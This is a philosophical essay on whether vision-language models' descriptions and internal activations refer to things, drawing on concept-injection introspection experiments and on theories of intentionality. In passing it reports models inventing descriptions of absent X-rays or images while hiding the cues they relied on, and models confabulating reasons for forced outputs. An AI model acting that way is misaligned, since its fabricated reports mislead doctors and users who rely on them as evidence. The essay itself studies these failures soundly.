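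When a model reports a cat as a dog, the intentional object is a dog and the material object is the cat. When the picture is missing, there is an intentional object but no material one, as in a total hallucination. A person who hallucinates can take back "I saw a pile of leaves" or keep it as a description of how things looked to her. Anscombe's example is the philosopher H. H. Price, who took mescaline and described a pile of leaves on his bed while knowing that there weren't any. A model can also take its statement back. It could keep the statement as a description of an appearance only if something inside it counts as an appearance, and a model that answered purely from the wording of the question probably has nothing of the kind.

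### The argument from hallucination

If a hallucination can be just like seeing, perhaps people never directly see the outside world. The traditional argument for this goes as follows:

1. A person could have a hallucination of a dog that she couldn't tell apart from seeing a dog.
2. If she can't tell them apart, she is aware of the same kind of thing in both cases.
3. In the hallucination there is no dog, so she is aware of something else, such as a mental image.
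4. Therefore, when she sees a dog, she is directly aware of that something else too.

A version for models doesn't need to mention awareness:

1. The same activations could occur with and without a dog.
2. If the activations are the same, the description reports the same thing.
3. When there is no dog, it reports something other than a dog.
4. Therefore, when there is a dog, it still reports something else, such as the activations themselves.

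The premise about activations isn't strictly true when the picture is missing. The model then has no visual tokens to process, and probes can sometimes detect signs of a mirage in its activations. The words may still match exactly, and Asadi and colleagues find that a mirage read in isolation can look just like a description of a real image, but this proves little because an eyewitness and a liar can also give the same testimony.

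In other cases, the premise is exactly true. If an image generator produced the same pixel values as a photograph of Bella, every activation would be the same for both pictures. A researcher could also set all the activations in one layer to the values that Bella's photograph produces, and the rest of the computation would be identical. Researchers can check whether two cases are indistinguishable for a model by comparing activations, whereas philosophers have to define "indistinguishable" for people by what a person could tell through introspection.

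Intentionalists deny that being in the same state means reporting the same thing. They hold that seeing a dog and hallucinating one have the same content, namely that there is a dog. The content is accurate in the first case and inaccurate in the second, but it isn't something the person sees instead of the dog. An intentionalist about models would say that two identical sets of activations have the same content, even if that content is accurate in only one case.

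Anscombe's diagnosis is similar, but her criticisms also apply to representationalist theories. She thinks that defenders of mental images start from a harmless remark about grammar, "The visual impression is what you see", and wrongly conclude that you see an impression. This is like concluding that John sent Mary a direct object because "a book" is the direct object in "John sent Mary a book". She also thinks that their opponents are wrong if they insist that people can never, in any ordinary sense, see what isn't there.

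Disjunctivists, such as John McDowell, reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of state. In their view, when someone sees a dog, the dog is part of what makes her state the kind of state it is. No dog plays this role when she hallucinates one, and the two states may have nothing in common except that she can't tell them apart.

If a system has no experience, a disjunctivist can't find any difference between identical activations in it, but can still classify them by their causes. A burn from a sunlamp isn't a sunburn, even if it matches one cell for cell. Similarly, one set of activations can carry information from Bella while an identical set does not. The activations alone are enough to predict the model's next word, but we also need to know their history to decide whether Bella's coat can make the description true or false.

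These classifications don't conflict. Intentionalists and disjunctivists disagree about the nature of human experience, so if a model has no experience, much of their dispute doesn't apply to it. They could still disagree about whether Bella herself is part of the content of the state that her photograph produced. Neither side has to accept that the description is about something present in both cases. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading as a working one in a room at 20 degrees, but that doesn't mean the working thermometer measures only itself.

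### Right about the wrist, without an X-ray

A mirage can also be right about the patient. Suppose a patient describes a bad fall and a swollen wrist and asks a model what her X-ray shows, but nobody has X-rayed her yet. The model answers, "The X-ray shows a fracture of the left wrist", and her left wrist is indeed broken. The model is right about the wrist but not about the X-ray, because its claim about the X-ray is false on Russell's view and has no truth value on Strawson's. Asadi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a mirage can be "correct in every sense".

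It is harder to find anything untrue in the answer if the patient has an X-ray but forgot to attach it. Her phrase "my X-ray" refers to the file on her computer, and the model's reply may refer to the same file because her question does. If the file shows a fracture of the left wrist, the whole sentence may be true. Even so, it isn't a report of the X-ray, because the file had no influence on it. The model would have written the same thing if the file had shown a healthy wrist. Anscombe's hallucinating man hits his father by a similar accident.

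Donnellan gives an example of a phrase that fits something by luck. Someone who predicted in 1960 that "the Republican candidate for president in 1964" would be a conservative used a phrase that fitted Barry Goldwater. But if the speaker had no idea Goldwater would be the candidate, it would be odd to say they were talking about him.

The difference between a lucky answer and a report matters to anyone who uses the answer as evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of patients with these symptoms have a broken wrist, and that a model without their X-rays always answers "fracture" (the figures are invented). It is right 60 percent of the time, but its answer tells a doctor nothing new, and the probability of a fracture stays at 60 percent. Now suppose that a model reads the X-rays and gets 95 percent of both broken and healthy wrists right. When it reports a fracture, the probability rises to

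$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05} \approx 0.97$$

A doctor who mistakes the mirage for a reading of an X-ray will go from 60 to 97 percent without any new evidence.

The model's answer may still be a sensible inference from the symptoms. A nurse who hears the same story over the phone might reasonably say "That sounds broken", but doesn't claim to have looked at an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues found that when no picture is present, models often describe an image that would support their answer and don't mention the cues they rely on. The description seems to be based on the diagnosis, whereas a real report bases the diagnosis on the image.

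Being reliably right doesn't make such answers reports either. The text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays was right too often for luck to explain. But the patterns it had learned wouldn't help with a patient whose X-ray showed something the question didn't hint at.

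## When a report is about the model's own internal activations

In all five cases, the network computes activations that lead directly to the description. This is true even when the picture is generated and there is no real dog behind it, or when there is no picture at all, as in a mirage. If all the descriptions have to be about the same sort of thing, activations are the obvious candidate.

Researchers can also sometimes read a coming report off the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method for this, the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ also changes the activations in the final layer, from which the model computes its next word. The lens averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

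$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the activation in the text and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. In one example, the list for a middle layer showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised an image of a face. The evidence is thinner for mirages. The probes that Ben-Levi and colleagues trained could read off whether an answer was mirage-like, but not which object the model was reporting.

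### Sense data

Philosophers once made a similar proposal about people. In the early twentieth century, Russell, G. E. Moore, H. H. Price and others held that we directly perceive only sense data, which exist only in the mind. According to the theory, when a round coin looks oval from the side, the viewer is directly aware of something else that is oval. Price found that he could doubt whether there was a tomato in front of him, but not that he was aware of something red and round. In this view, illusions, hallucinations and ordinary perception all have the same kind of object, just as a model's descriptions would all be about its activations.

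Nobody doubts that activations exist, which gives them one advantage over sense data. But sense data were supposed to have the properties that things appear to have, so on Price's view the sense datum really was red. Activations, like pixel arrays, aren't brown, so someone who thinks the description is about activations would have to take "There is a brown dog on the sofa" to mean that the model is in the state that brown dogs on sofas normally produce. This might be true, but it still identifies the state by referring to dogs, and no English speaker uses the sentence that way.

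The mistake is again to confuse a vehicle with its content. With a good enough scanner, a neurologist might predict from a person's brain state that the person is about to say "dog", but the person would still be talking about a dog, not their brain. Activations are present whenever a model describes an image, but that doesn't make them the subject of the description, just as a conversation isn't usually about the air passing through the speaker's throat. Even the Jacobian lens gives the word "face", which names what the activation may represent, not the activation itself.

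### Conditions for a report about an internal state

People do sometimes talk about their internal states, as when someone says "I'm thinking of a dog". A model's report is about an internal state in this way if it meets three conditions:

1. *Attribution*: the report's content attributes a state to the system.
2. *Truth*: whether the report is true depends on that state.
3. *Route*: the report varies with the state, by a route that doesn't pass through the output text.

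The attribution and truth conditions determine what the sentence is about. The route condition distinguishes a report from a lucky guess or an inference any reader could make. If a model has mentioned bread five times and then writes "I seem to be thinking about bread", it may only be inferring this from its own text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also requires a metacognitive representation for introspective awareness, meaning that the model internally registers a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Suppose somebody stimulates a model's activations so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might answer "I am thinking about love", using the first four words because of the question and the last because of the stimulation. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, but the sentence still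 attributes a state to the model and may be true because of that state. The same holds for a dashboard that displays "My tank is nearly empty", so a sentence can be about an internal state even if nothing like introspection produced it.

The table applies the conditions to three things a model might write about a photograph.

| Sentence | Attribution | Truth | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a dog" | no | no | yes |
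| "It looks like a dog to me" | depends on the use | depends on the use | probably |
| "My dog feature is active" | yes | yes | needs testing |

"There is a dog" varies with the model's activations but doesn't mention them, and it can be false while the "dog" state is active. The argument that the words refer to activations is that activations cause the words and let researchers predict them. Both facts concern only the route condition, which "There is a dog" meets without being about activations.

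"It looks like a dog to me" is harder to interpret because "looks" has several uses. "It looks like rain" is a cautious claim about the weather. "The top line looks longer" can describe how a figure appears to people in general. Someone who says that a coin looks oval from where she is sitting may be describing her own experience. When a model writes "It looks like a dog to me" about a blurry photograph, the most natural interpretation is that it is making a cautious claim about what the picture shows. Replying that the animal is a cat would correct that claim, but a speaker who was describing an appearance could accept the reply and add that it still looks like a dog to her. If a model has no experience, the nearest thing to an appearance it could be describing is how its network classifies the picture.

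The best way to answer a question about oneself may be to consider something else. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a view of self-knowledge on which people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could likewise answer "Does this look like a dog to you?" just by processing the picture again. It needn't have monitored its own states, even though its answer would attribute something to itself.

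"My dog feature is active" clearly attributes a state to the model. The sentence is false if the feature is inactive, even if the picture shows a dog. But a model that has learned a little about neural networks could guess that a photograph of a dog activates such a feature. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where researchers computed labels from models' activations and the models learned from examples to predict their own labels. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels about as well, so the models' success didn't show that they had any special access to their activations. A better test has to change the activations without changing the input.

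### Inserting a concept

Lindsey did this with text-only conversations in a study that Anthropic announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025). For each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added a word's vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer.

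A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent and claimed detection before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written the word could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

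Some of the failures are also informative. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the model's words, but its claim about itself was false. With "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer, so its report failed the route condition. After a strong injection of "dust", the model said there was a faint speck of dust, which is a claim about its surroundings, not itself.

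*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected concept in 54 percent of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 percent, with no false claims in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 75 percent of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but at later layers it made the model mention the right concept much less often.

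Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. In their view, the models name the right concept only because the injection makes them likely to talk about it. If so, a model that says "I detect an injected thought about apples" after an injection of "bread" may be correctly reporting an unusual state but making up its content.

Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into another model as often as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 percent of coherent trials. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of those reports.

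Singh and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are always true together. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody intervened on its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The reports therefore seem to track whether the model's state is unusual rather than whether somebody has intervened.

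Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule might detect injections reliably without monitoring its own states as such, because one state can vary with another without being about it. This is a good argument against inferring introspection from accuracy. It is less of a problem for what the printed sentence refers to, because the sentence is about altered activations in virtue of what its English words mean.

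*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the route from an injected vector to the model's report of it. Soon after the injection layer, some features respond to injected vectors, with different vectors activating different features. These features suppress later "gate" features that otherwise lead the model to answer no. This supports a route from the altered activations to the word "yes" that doesn't pass through the output text. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting an injection and identifying it.

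### Seen or injected?

A vision-language model can report an injected concept as part of a picture, a mistake that a text-only model can't make. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and 150 concepts. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject thoughts and that these were separate from the image. The models then had to name the main object they saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name it.

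Only Gemma 3 27B clearly passed the basic test. The researchers showed it a plain grey image and injected a concept while it wrote its answer. In 35 percent of trials, it reported the thought and named it correctly without also reporting it as seen. It claimed an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When the researchers injected the concept in the same way but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model named the concept 3 percent of the time, so the effect isn't just a tendency to say the injected word. Qwen3-VL-8B said it detected an injection in 61 percent of the trials that had one, but named the concept in only 3 percent.

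Gemma's reports also depended on where the concept entered the network. The table shows results with a grey image, in percent of trials.

| Where the researchers added the concept | Reported as seen | Claimed an injection | Correctly reported as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the model answered (layer 37) | 23 | 45 | 35 |
| At the visual tokens (layer 5) | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| At the visual tokens (layer 21) | 47 | 0 | 0 |
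| Inside the vision encoder (layer 26) | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The rows also differed in the kind and strength of vector, so position may not be the only cause. Random vectors at the visual tokens led the model to report an injection in up to 46 percent of trials. The model can therefore respond to a disturbance there as an anomaly, but it tends to report a pizza in the picture when the disturbance resembles a pizza.

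The strength of the injection also mattered. When the researchers doubled it at layer 37, Gemma reported seeing the concept in 51 percent of trials. When the picture contained a real object, the model usually named the object correctly, but its correct reports of the injected thought fell from 35 to 3 percent. Replacing the picture's visual tokens with those of a grey image restored the reports if done by layer 15, but not at layer 25 or later. By then, information from the picture had apparently reached the positions where the model processes text.

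Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts or injections. For each photograph, they chose an object that wasn't in it. None of the original captions mentioned the absent object, but 87 percent did after the researchers added the object's visual vector at the visual tokens. When they instead asked directly whether the object was in the image, adding the vector raised the share of yes answers only from 7 percent to between 12 and 19 percent, and unrelated or random vectors had similar effects. A direct question such as "Is there a pizza in the image?" would therefore miss most of the errors that appear in captions.

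### "I see a bridge"

Suppose a researcher gives a model a plain grey image, adds a vector for bridges to the model's activations, and asks what it sees. The injection could cause the model to reply either "I see a bridge" or "Something about a bridge is active in me". The first reply is about the picture, so it is false even though the bridge vector is active. The second is about the model's activations and may be true whatever the picture shows, assuming that "me" refers to the system that produced the text.

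The researcher can still use "I see a bridge" as evidence about the activations. In the same way, a doctor uses "The room is spinning" as evidence about a patient's inner ear, although the patient is talking about the room.

A reply such as "I'm getting a bridge" could be a casual description of the picture or a remark about the model's own state. Follow-up questions could distinguish the two readings.

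| Follow-up | If the reply was about the picture | If it was about an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is the bridge?" | it should have a place in the picture | it needn't have one |
| "The picture is plain grey. Were you wrong?" | yes | not necessarily |
| "Should other people find a bridge in this picture?" | yes | there is no reason to expect it |
| "Could the reply have been true with no bridge vector active?" | yes, if the picture had shown a bridge | no |

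The model might answer these questions by interpreting its earlier words, as any reader could. To check, the researcher could show the same conversation to a copy of the model that never received the injection. If the copy gives the same answers, they show how the model interprets the reply but aren't evidence that it can access its earlier state. The researcher could also compare the answers with those the model gives after a prompt that merely suggests bridges, as in Singh and colleagues' control.

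There is some evidence that answers to follow-up questions can depend on more than the text. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers forced a Claude model's reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say this. The model usually said it was an accident. If they had added the "bread" vector to its activations before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented an explanation. Adding the vector after the forced word didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier activations, even though the model hadn't chosen the word.

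### Trained habits of speech

Models learn from text in which people say "It looks like a dog to me" and "I was thinking of a bridge", so they may produce such sentences wherever a person would. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions earlier work that assumed models' self-reports were unreliable because training rewarded models for reproducing human text and not for describing themselves accurately.

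Later training can have the opposite effect, since developers often train models to deny having thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of injected concepts from 11 to 64 percent, while false claims rose from 0 to 7 percent. A "no" from the ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal to report. But undoing all of the later training wouldn't make the model's reports reliable, because before that training it claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one.

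Small changes in wording can also change what a model reports about the same injection. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues removed the sentence saying that thoughts were separate from the image, Gemma's correct thought reports fell from 35 to 10 percent, and its reports of seeing the concept rose from 23 to 65 percent of trials. When they asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, the correct reports disappeared. Another version of the prompt led Gemma to claim an injected thought for 93 percent of the pictures when there had been no injection, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog.

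In one case, the researchers showed that the missing reports came from how the model answered. They found a direction in the activations that separated trials where the model leaned towards yes from trials where it leaned towards no. When they asked about the injection first, adding this direction brought correct reports back to 39 percent, so the model still had the information it needed to name the concept. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's experiment, adding the direction produced more yes answers, but the model still reported the concept as something it saw.

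The same problem affects the follow-up questions about the bridge. A model that takes back "I see a bridge" when told that the picture is grey might be treating its reply as a claim about the picture, or it might withdraw almost anything a user disputes. Researchers could check by also telling the model this when the picture does show a bridge. If it withdraws its reply just as readily, the withdrawal is weak evidence of what the reply referred to.

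## Whether reference requires conscious experience

A sign that reads "Beware of the dog" is about dogs only because people write and read English. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which is aboutness that something has because others use or interpret it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has by itself. A homeowner's thought about her dog seems to have original intentionality, since nobody has to interpret the thought to make it about the dog.

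The word "dog" in a model's description can have derived intentionality whatever happens inside the model. The activations that produce the word are a harder case, because they aren't words in a language that people already use. Some philosophers hold that only conscious experience can give a state original intentionality. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Nobody knows whether any current model has such states. If these philosophers are right and models have no conscious states, no activation in a model is about dogs in its own right, however reliably it tracks them.

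### Searle's connection principle

In *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, Müller (2005) retells John Searle's best-known argument about machines, the Chinese room. Searle imagines doing the work of a computer's processor. He sits in a room, receives Chinese symbols that he can't read, and follows an English manual that tells him which symbols to send out. He would never come to understand Chinese this way, and he concludes that a computer wouldn't understand anything either.

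Some critics replied that a computer with cameras would be connected to the things its symbols stand for. Searle answered that the camera's output would be "just more Chinese" to the man in the room. On this view, adding images to a language model only gives it more numbers to process. Müller agrees that cameras wouldn't help the man, but thinks any solution has to involve the whole system and its causal relation to the world. The man plays only the part of the processor, so he might lack an understanding that the whole system has, just as no single neuron understands English.

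Searle later gave a more general argument, for what he called the connection principle. A simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) runs as follows:

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape, which means that it represents its object in a particular way. Someone can think about Superman without thinking of him as Clark Kent.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
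3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

A sleeping person's belief that grass is green passes this test, because it can give rise to a conscious thought. Many of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists describe, such as representations of grammar, don't pass. A model's activations wouldn't either, if the model can't have conscious states.

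Most of the criticism concerns the premise that aspectual shape requires consciousness. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind. A model might have one pattern of activations for "Superman" and another for "Clark Kent", and steering with each might lead it to describe the same man differently. That would look like representing him in two ways. Searle would reply that no functional facts can determine how something is represented. But that reply seems to assume that a way of representing something is a way it seems to a conscious subject. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle had smuggled consciousness into the idea of aspectual shape.

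It is also hard to say what makes a state potentially conscious. If the state must be able to become conscious in the system as it is, a belief would stop being about anything if a brain injury blocked the person's access to it. If the state only has to be able to become conscious after some change to the system, a model's activations might qualify, because nobody knows which changes would make a model conscious.

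### Theories that start from experience

Searle's principle is an early version of what philosophers now call the phenomenal intentionality theory. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel contrasts this theory with those on which aboutness first arises when internal states begin to track things in the environment. He thinks aboutness first arises with a certain kind of experience. Both sides agree that language and pictures get their aboutness from something else.

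The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the theory:

- *Weak*: experience alone gives some states their content.
- *Moderate*: every state with content gets it at least partly from experience.
- *Strong*: every state with content gets it from its own experiential character. Angela Mendelovici defends this version.

The weak version has no consequences for a system without experience, so the arguments need to support one of the others, and many don't. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that the felt side of the mind and its aboutness are independent. They point out that when someone sees a red pen on a table, the red already appears as the colour of an object at a certain place in a room. They conclude that much of our intentionality is "constitutively determined by phenomenology alone". *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* explains that, on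 this view, the states have their content by virtue of the experience, which is a stronger claim than that a law of nature links experience to content.

Brian Loar and others also appeal to a brain in a vat. A computer gives the brain exactly the stimulation that an ordinary person's brain receives. When the ordinary person believes that she is on a beach, the brain in the vat seems to believe this too, although it has never been near a beach. If so, the belief can't get its content from contact with beaches. Robert Wilson objected that such intuitions depend on the theory they are supposed to support. The two brains also match in all their internal processing, so someone who thinks that internal processing determines content can explain the apparently shared belief without mentioning experience.

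If these arguments work, they show that experience is enough for content, but a system without experience might get content some other way. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience determines the content of anything beyond perception, even in people. The moderate and strong versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates them, are claims about the states that actually exist, so they allow that intentional states with no connection to consciousness are possible. Someone who applies them to a new kind of system therefore has to argue that it isn't an exception.

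*Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality* (Bourget 2019) describes Loar as an influential critic of attempts to explain intentionality by causal relations and functional roles. But Loar accepted, much as Kripke and Putnam did, that such relations help fix what we refer to. In his view, experience makes a thought *purport* to refer, and the thought's internal content determines which external relations matter. A photograph links a model's activations to Bella, but also to the camera and the file. If Loar is right, a model without experience has nothing that makes the link to Bella the one that matters for reference.

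### The argument from indeterminacy

Another argument does aim to show that nothing except experience could do the job. It adapts an example from W. V. Quine, who used rabbits:

1. The causal and functional facts about a thinker leave open whether a state represents dogs or undetached dog parts, such as legs and ears that are still joined to a dog.
2. People's thoughts are determinately about dogs.
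3. So something other than causal and functional facts must settle their content.
4. Experience can settle it, because thinking about dogs feels different from thinking about undetached dog parts.
5. So experience settles it.

The first premise is hard to refute, even though it sounds silly. Wherever there is a dog, there are undetached dog parts, so a state that tracks one tracks the other. A probe trained to detect dogs would be equally accurate at detecting undetached dog parts, and steering would have the same effect under either description. The model's training doesn't obviously settle which one the state refers to, since a state that was useful for detecting dogs was just as useful for detecting their undetached parts.

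Kripke made a similar point about arithmetic with an invented operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as if "plus" meant quus. Asking what the person *would* say about larger numbers doesn't settle which they meant, because people have only finitely many dispositions. This limit isn't a problem for a model such as Gemma 3, which takes pictures of a fixed size. The number of possible pictures is finite, so in principle somebody could calculate the model's response to every one, but that still wouldn't show which responses were mistakes.

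We could resist the first premise by looking at how the model uses the state. A dog has many parts, so a model that answers "one" when asked how many there are seems to be counting dogs. Quine anticipated this sort of reply. If "how many" means "how many sets of parts joined into a single animal", the answer is one on either interpretation. We can reject such interpretations as unnatural, but then we need to explain why naturalness matters to content, as Schulte tried to do for perception. Woodward thinks this whole approach fails because causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another.

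The second premise may also be too strong. Even if it is indeterminate whether a model's "dog" state refers to dogs or to dog parts, the state could still misrepresent a cat, because a cat is neither. That much indeterminacy would not affect most of what users care about.

I doubt whether many readers can detect the feeling that the fourth premise needs.

 

Horgan and Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They claim that the two readings feel different even though the words sound the same. Opponents attribute the difference to mental images. In *Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003), Wilson tried the reverse experiment by having the same thought twice, that George Bush was president. The first time, the thought came with sounds and images from a televised speech. The second time, he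 noticed nothing particularly Bush-like.

Adam Pautz, who accepts a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, raises a different problem. If the first premise covers all physical facts, as some defenders intend, and experience settles what those facts leave open, then experience can't itself be physical. Anyone who thinks that experiences are brain processes must then explain why these processes can fix content when others can't. Experience may not be enough for accuracy conditions either. *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (Mendelovici 2023) discusses David Papineau's view that how sensory experiences feel doesn't by itself give them truth conditions.

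### Conscious attention and "that dog"

John Campbell argues for a narrower claim in *Reference and Consciousness*, that a person needs to attend consciously to an object to understand a perceptual demonstrative such as "that dog". If a friend on a crowded platform says "That man is waving at you", you may know that the friend means someone in the crowd, but you don't know which man until you pick him out. Campbell thinks experience of the object provides this knowledge. His claim leaves open whether unconscious states have other kinds of content.

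Blindsight is the obvious test of whether reference requires conscious experience. People with this condition have damage to visual areas of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Müller says they can still identify objects there and act on what they perceive without being aware of it. He thinks people without the condition do something similar in peripheral vision and in some very fast actions. If a patient successfully reaches for a cup he says he can't see, something in him seems to represent that particular cup.

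Campbell can accept this and still deny that the patient understands "that cup". Asked whether that cup is full, the patient can only guess. But if he learned to trust his guesses and began to volunteer them, he would know a good deal about the cup. A defender of Campbell could compare the patient to someone who knows from a well-informed friend that there is a cup on the left but doesn't have it in view. An opponent would say that picking out the cup requires only that information from it guide the patient's hand and judgements, as it does here. The two sides disagree about whether understanding a demonstrative means having reliable information about an object or being acquainted with it.

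Models have markers for the objects that matter to a question, but these select information for further processing, which people can also do without experience. (The "attention" in a language model's design is only a way of weighting vectors.) On Campbell's view, a model without experience therefore wouldn't understand its own phrase "that dog". The phrase could still refer for a sighted user who looks at the photograph and attends to the dog. If the user is blind, perhaps nobody attends to the dog in this way, and the user may have to understand the phrase as "the dog in my photograph".

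### Content without consciousness

Coelho Mollo and Millière state explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without being conscious, having a mind or understanding language. In their view, a theory of content should explain how errors are possible and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. A history of selection can provide that explanation, and steering experiments can test those predictions, without any assumption about experience.

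Much of cognitive science also explains how people parse sentences or guide their hands by attributing content to states that never become conscious. Mendelovici and others reply that they accept all of this science. They agree that unconscious states play functional roles and track things, and that it is useful to treat them *as if* they represented. They deny only that the states really do represent. This reply protects their theory from experiments, but it also makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears, because both sides would expect the same results from a probe for dogs.

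A more worrying objection is that too many things have functions. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that they never equated content with understanding. But if a designed function is enough for content, thermostats have content too, and learning that a model has as much content as a thermostat is not very interesting.

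Tyler Burge requires more for representation than Dretske does. According to *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023), Burge thinks Dretske made representation trivial by attributing it to bacteria. A bacterium that follows a magnetic field only registers information, and calling its state accurate or inaccurate doesn't help explain its behaviour. For Burge, real perception requires constancies, such as seeing an object as the same size when its distance changes, but perceptual representation can occur without awareness. Researchers could therefore test a vision encoder for constancies without first finding out whether it has experiences.

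Burge also thinks that biological functions can't explain accuracy, because a prey animal may survive by fleeing from predators that aren't there. De Sá Pereira replies with the example of a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger must track the deer's size and position as the light and distance change, and will probably go hungry if it gets them wrong. In such cases, being accurate is part of what the tiger's visual states are for.

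According to Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism, something has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do. A user who assumes that a model has registered a brown dog can predict that it will answer "brown" when asked about the dog's coat. If such predictions keep succeeding across many questions, then on this view the model has beliefs about the dog in the same sense as anyone else, whether or not it is conscious.

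Kriegel combines an appeal to interpretation with the claim that aboutness originates in conscious experience. He holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter, who is conscious and perfectly rational, would be disposed to attribute to it. A model's "dog" state could then be about dogs, but its aboutness would come from the experience of an interpreter who need not exist.

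Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, set consciousness aside and ask why an AI system's output means what it does. In their main example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't answer her question. With different training data, the same initial program might have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite films.

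The program was a credit scoring system because of its history. The programmers had trained it on millions of old cases and compared its outputs with scores from human credit assessors. Cappelen and Dever propose to explain the content of such outputs by factors outside the system, roughly as Kripke explained names, but without the parts of his theory that apply only to human beings. A captioning model has a similar history, with captions in place of credit scores.

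### Borrowed reference and reference of its own

The table sets out what these views imply for the internal states of a system that has no experience.

| View | What the states have |
|---|---|
| Searle's connection principle | no content, unless the states could become conscious |
| Strong phenomenal intentionality theory | no content, though treating them as having it may be useful |
| Kriegel's ideal interpreter | content borrowed from the interpreter |
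| Teleosemantics | content of their own, if training selected them for carrying information |
| Burge on perception | perceptual content of their own, if they show constancies |
| Dennett's interpretationism | content in the same sense as a person's states |
| Externalism about AI | content that depends on the system's causal history |

The word "dog" in the system's output can refer to dogs under all of these views. Even Searle can treat the model's description as he would treat the words on a sign. Readers and writers of English have experiences, and the word can get its reference from them. To deny that the word refers at all, one would also have to claim that each use of a word needs a conscious speaker behind it, which would mean that the words on signs don't refer either.

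However, a model's state can't borrow its reference from a word if people have no word for what the state tracks. Suppose a model trained on X-rays develops a state that tracks an early sign of disease that no doctor has noticed. On a teleosemantic view, the state may still represent the sign, because tracking it made the model's answers more accurate. On Searle's view, the state merely correlates with the sign until a doctor discovers the connection and starts to use the state as evidence.

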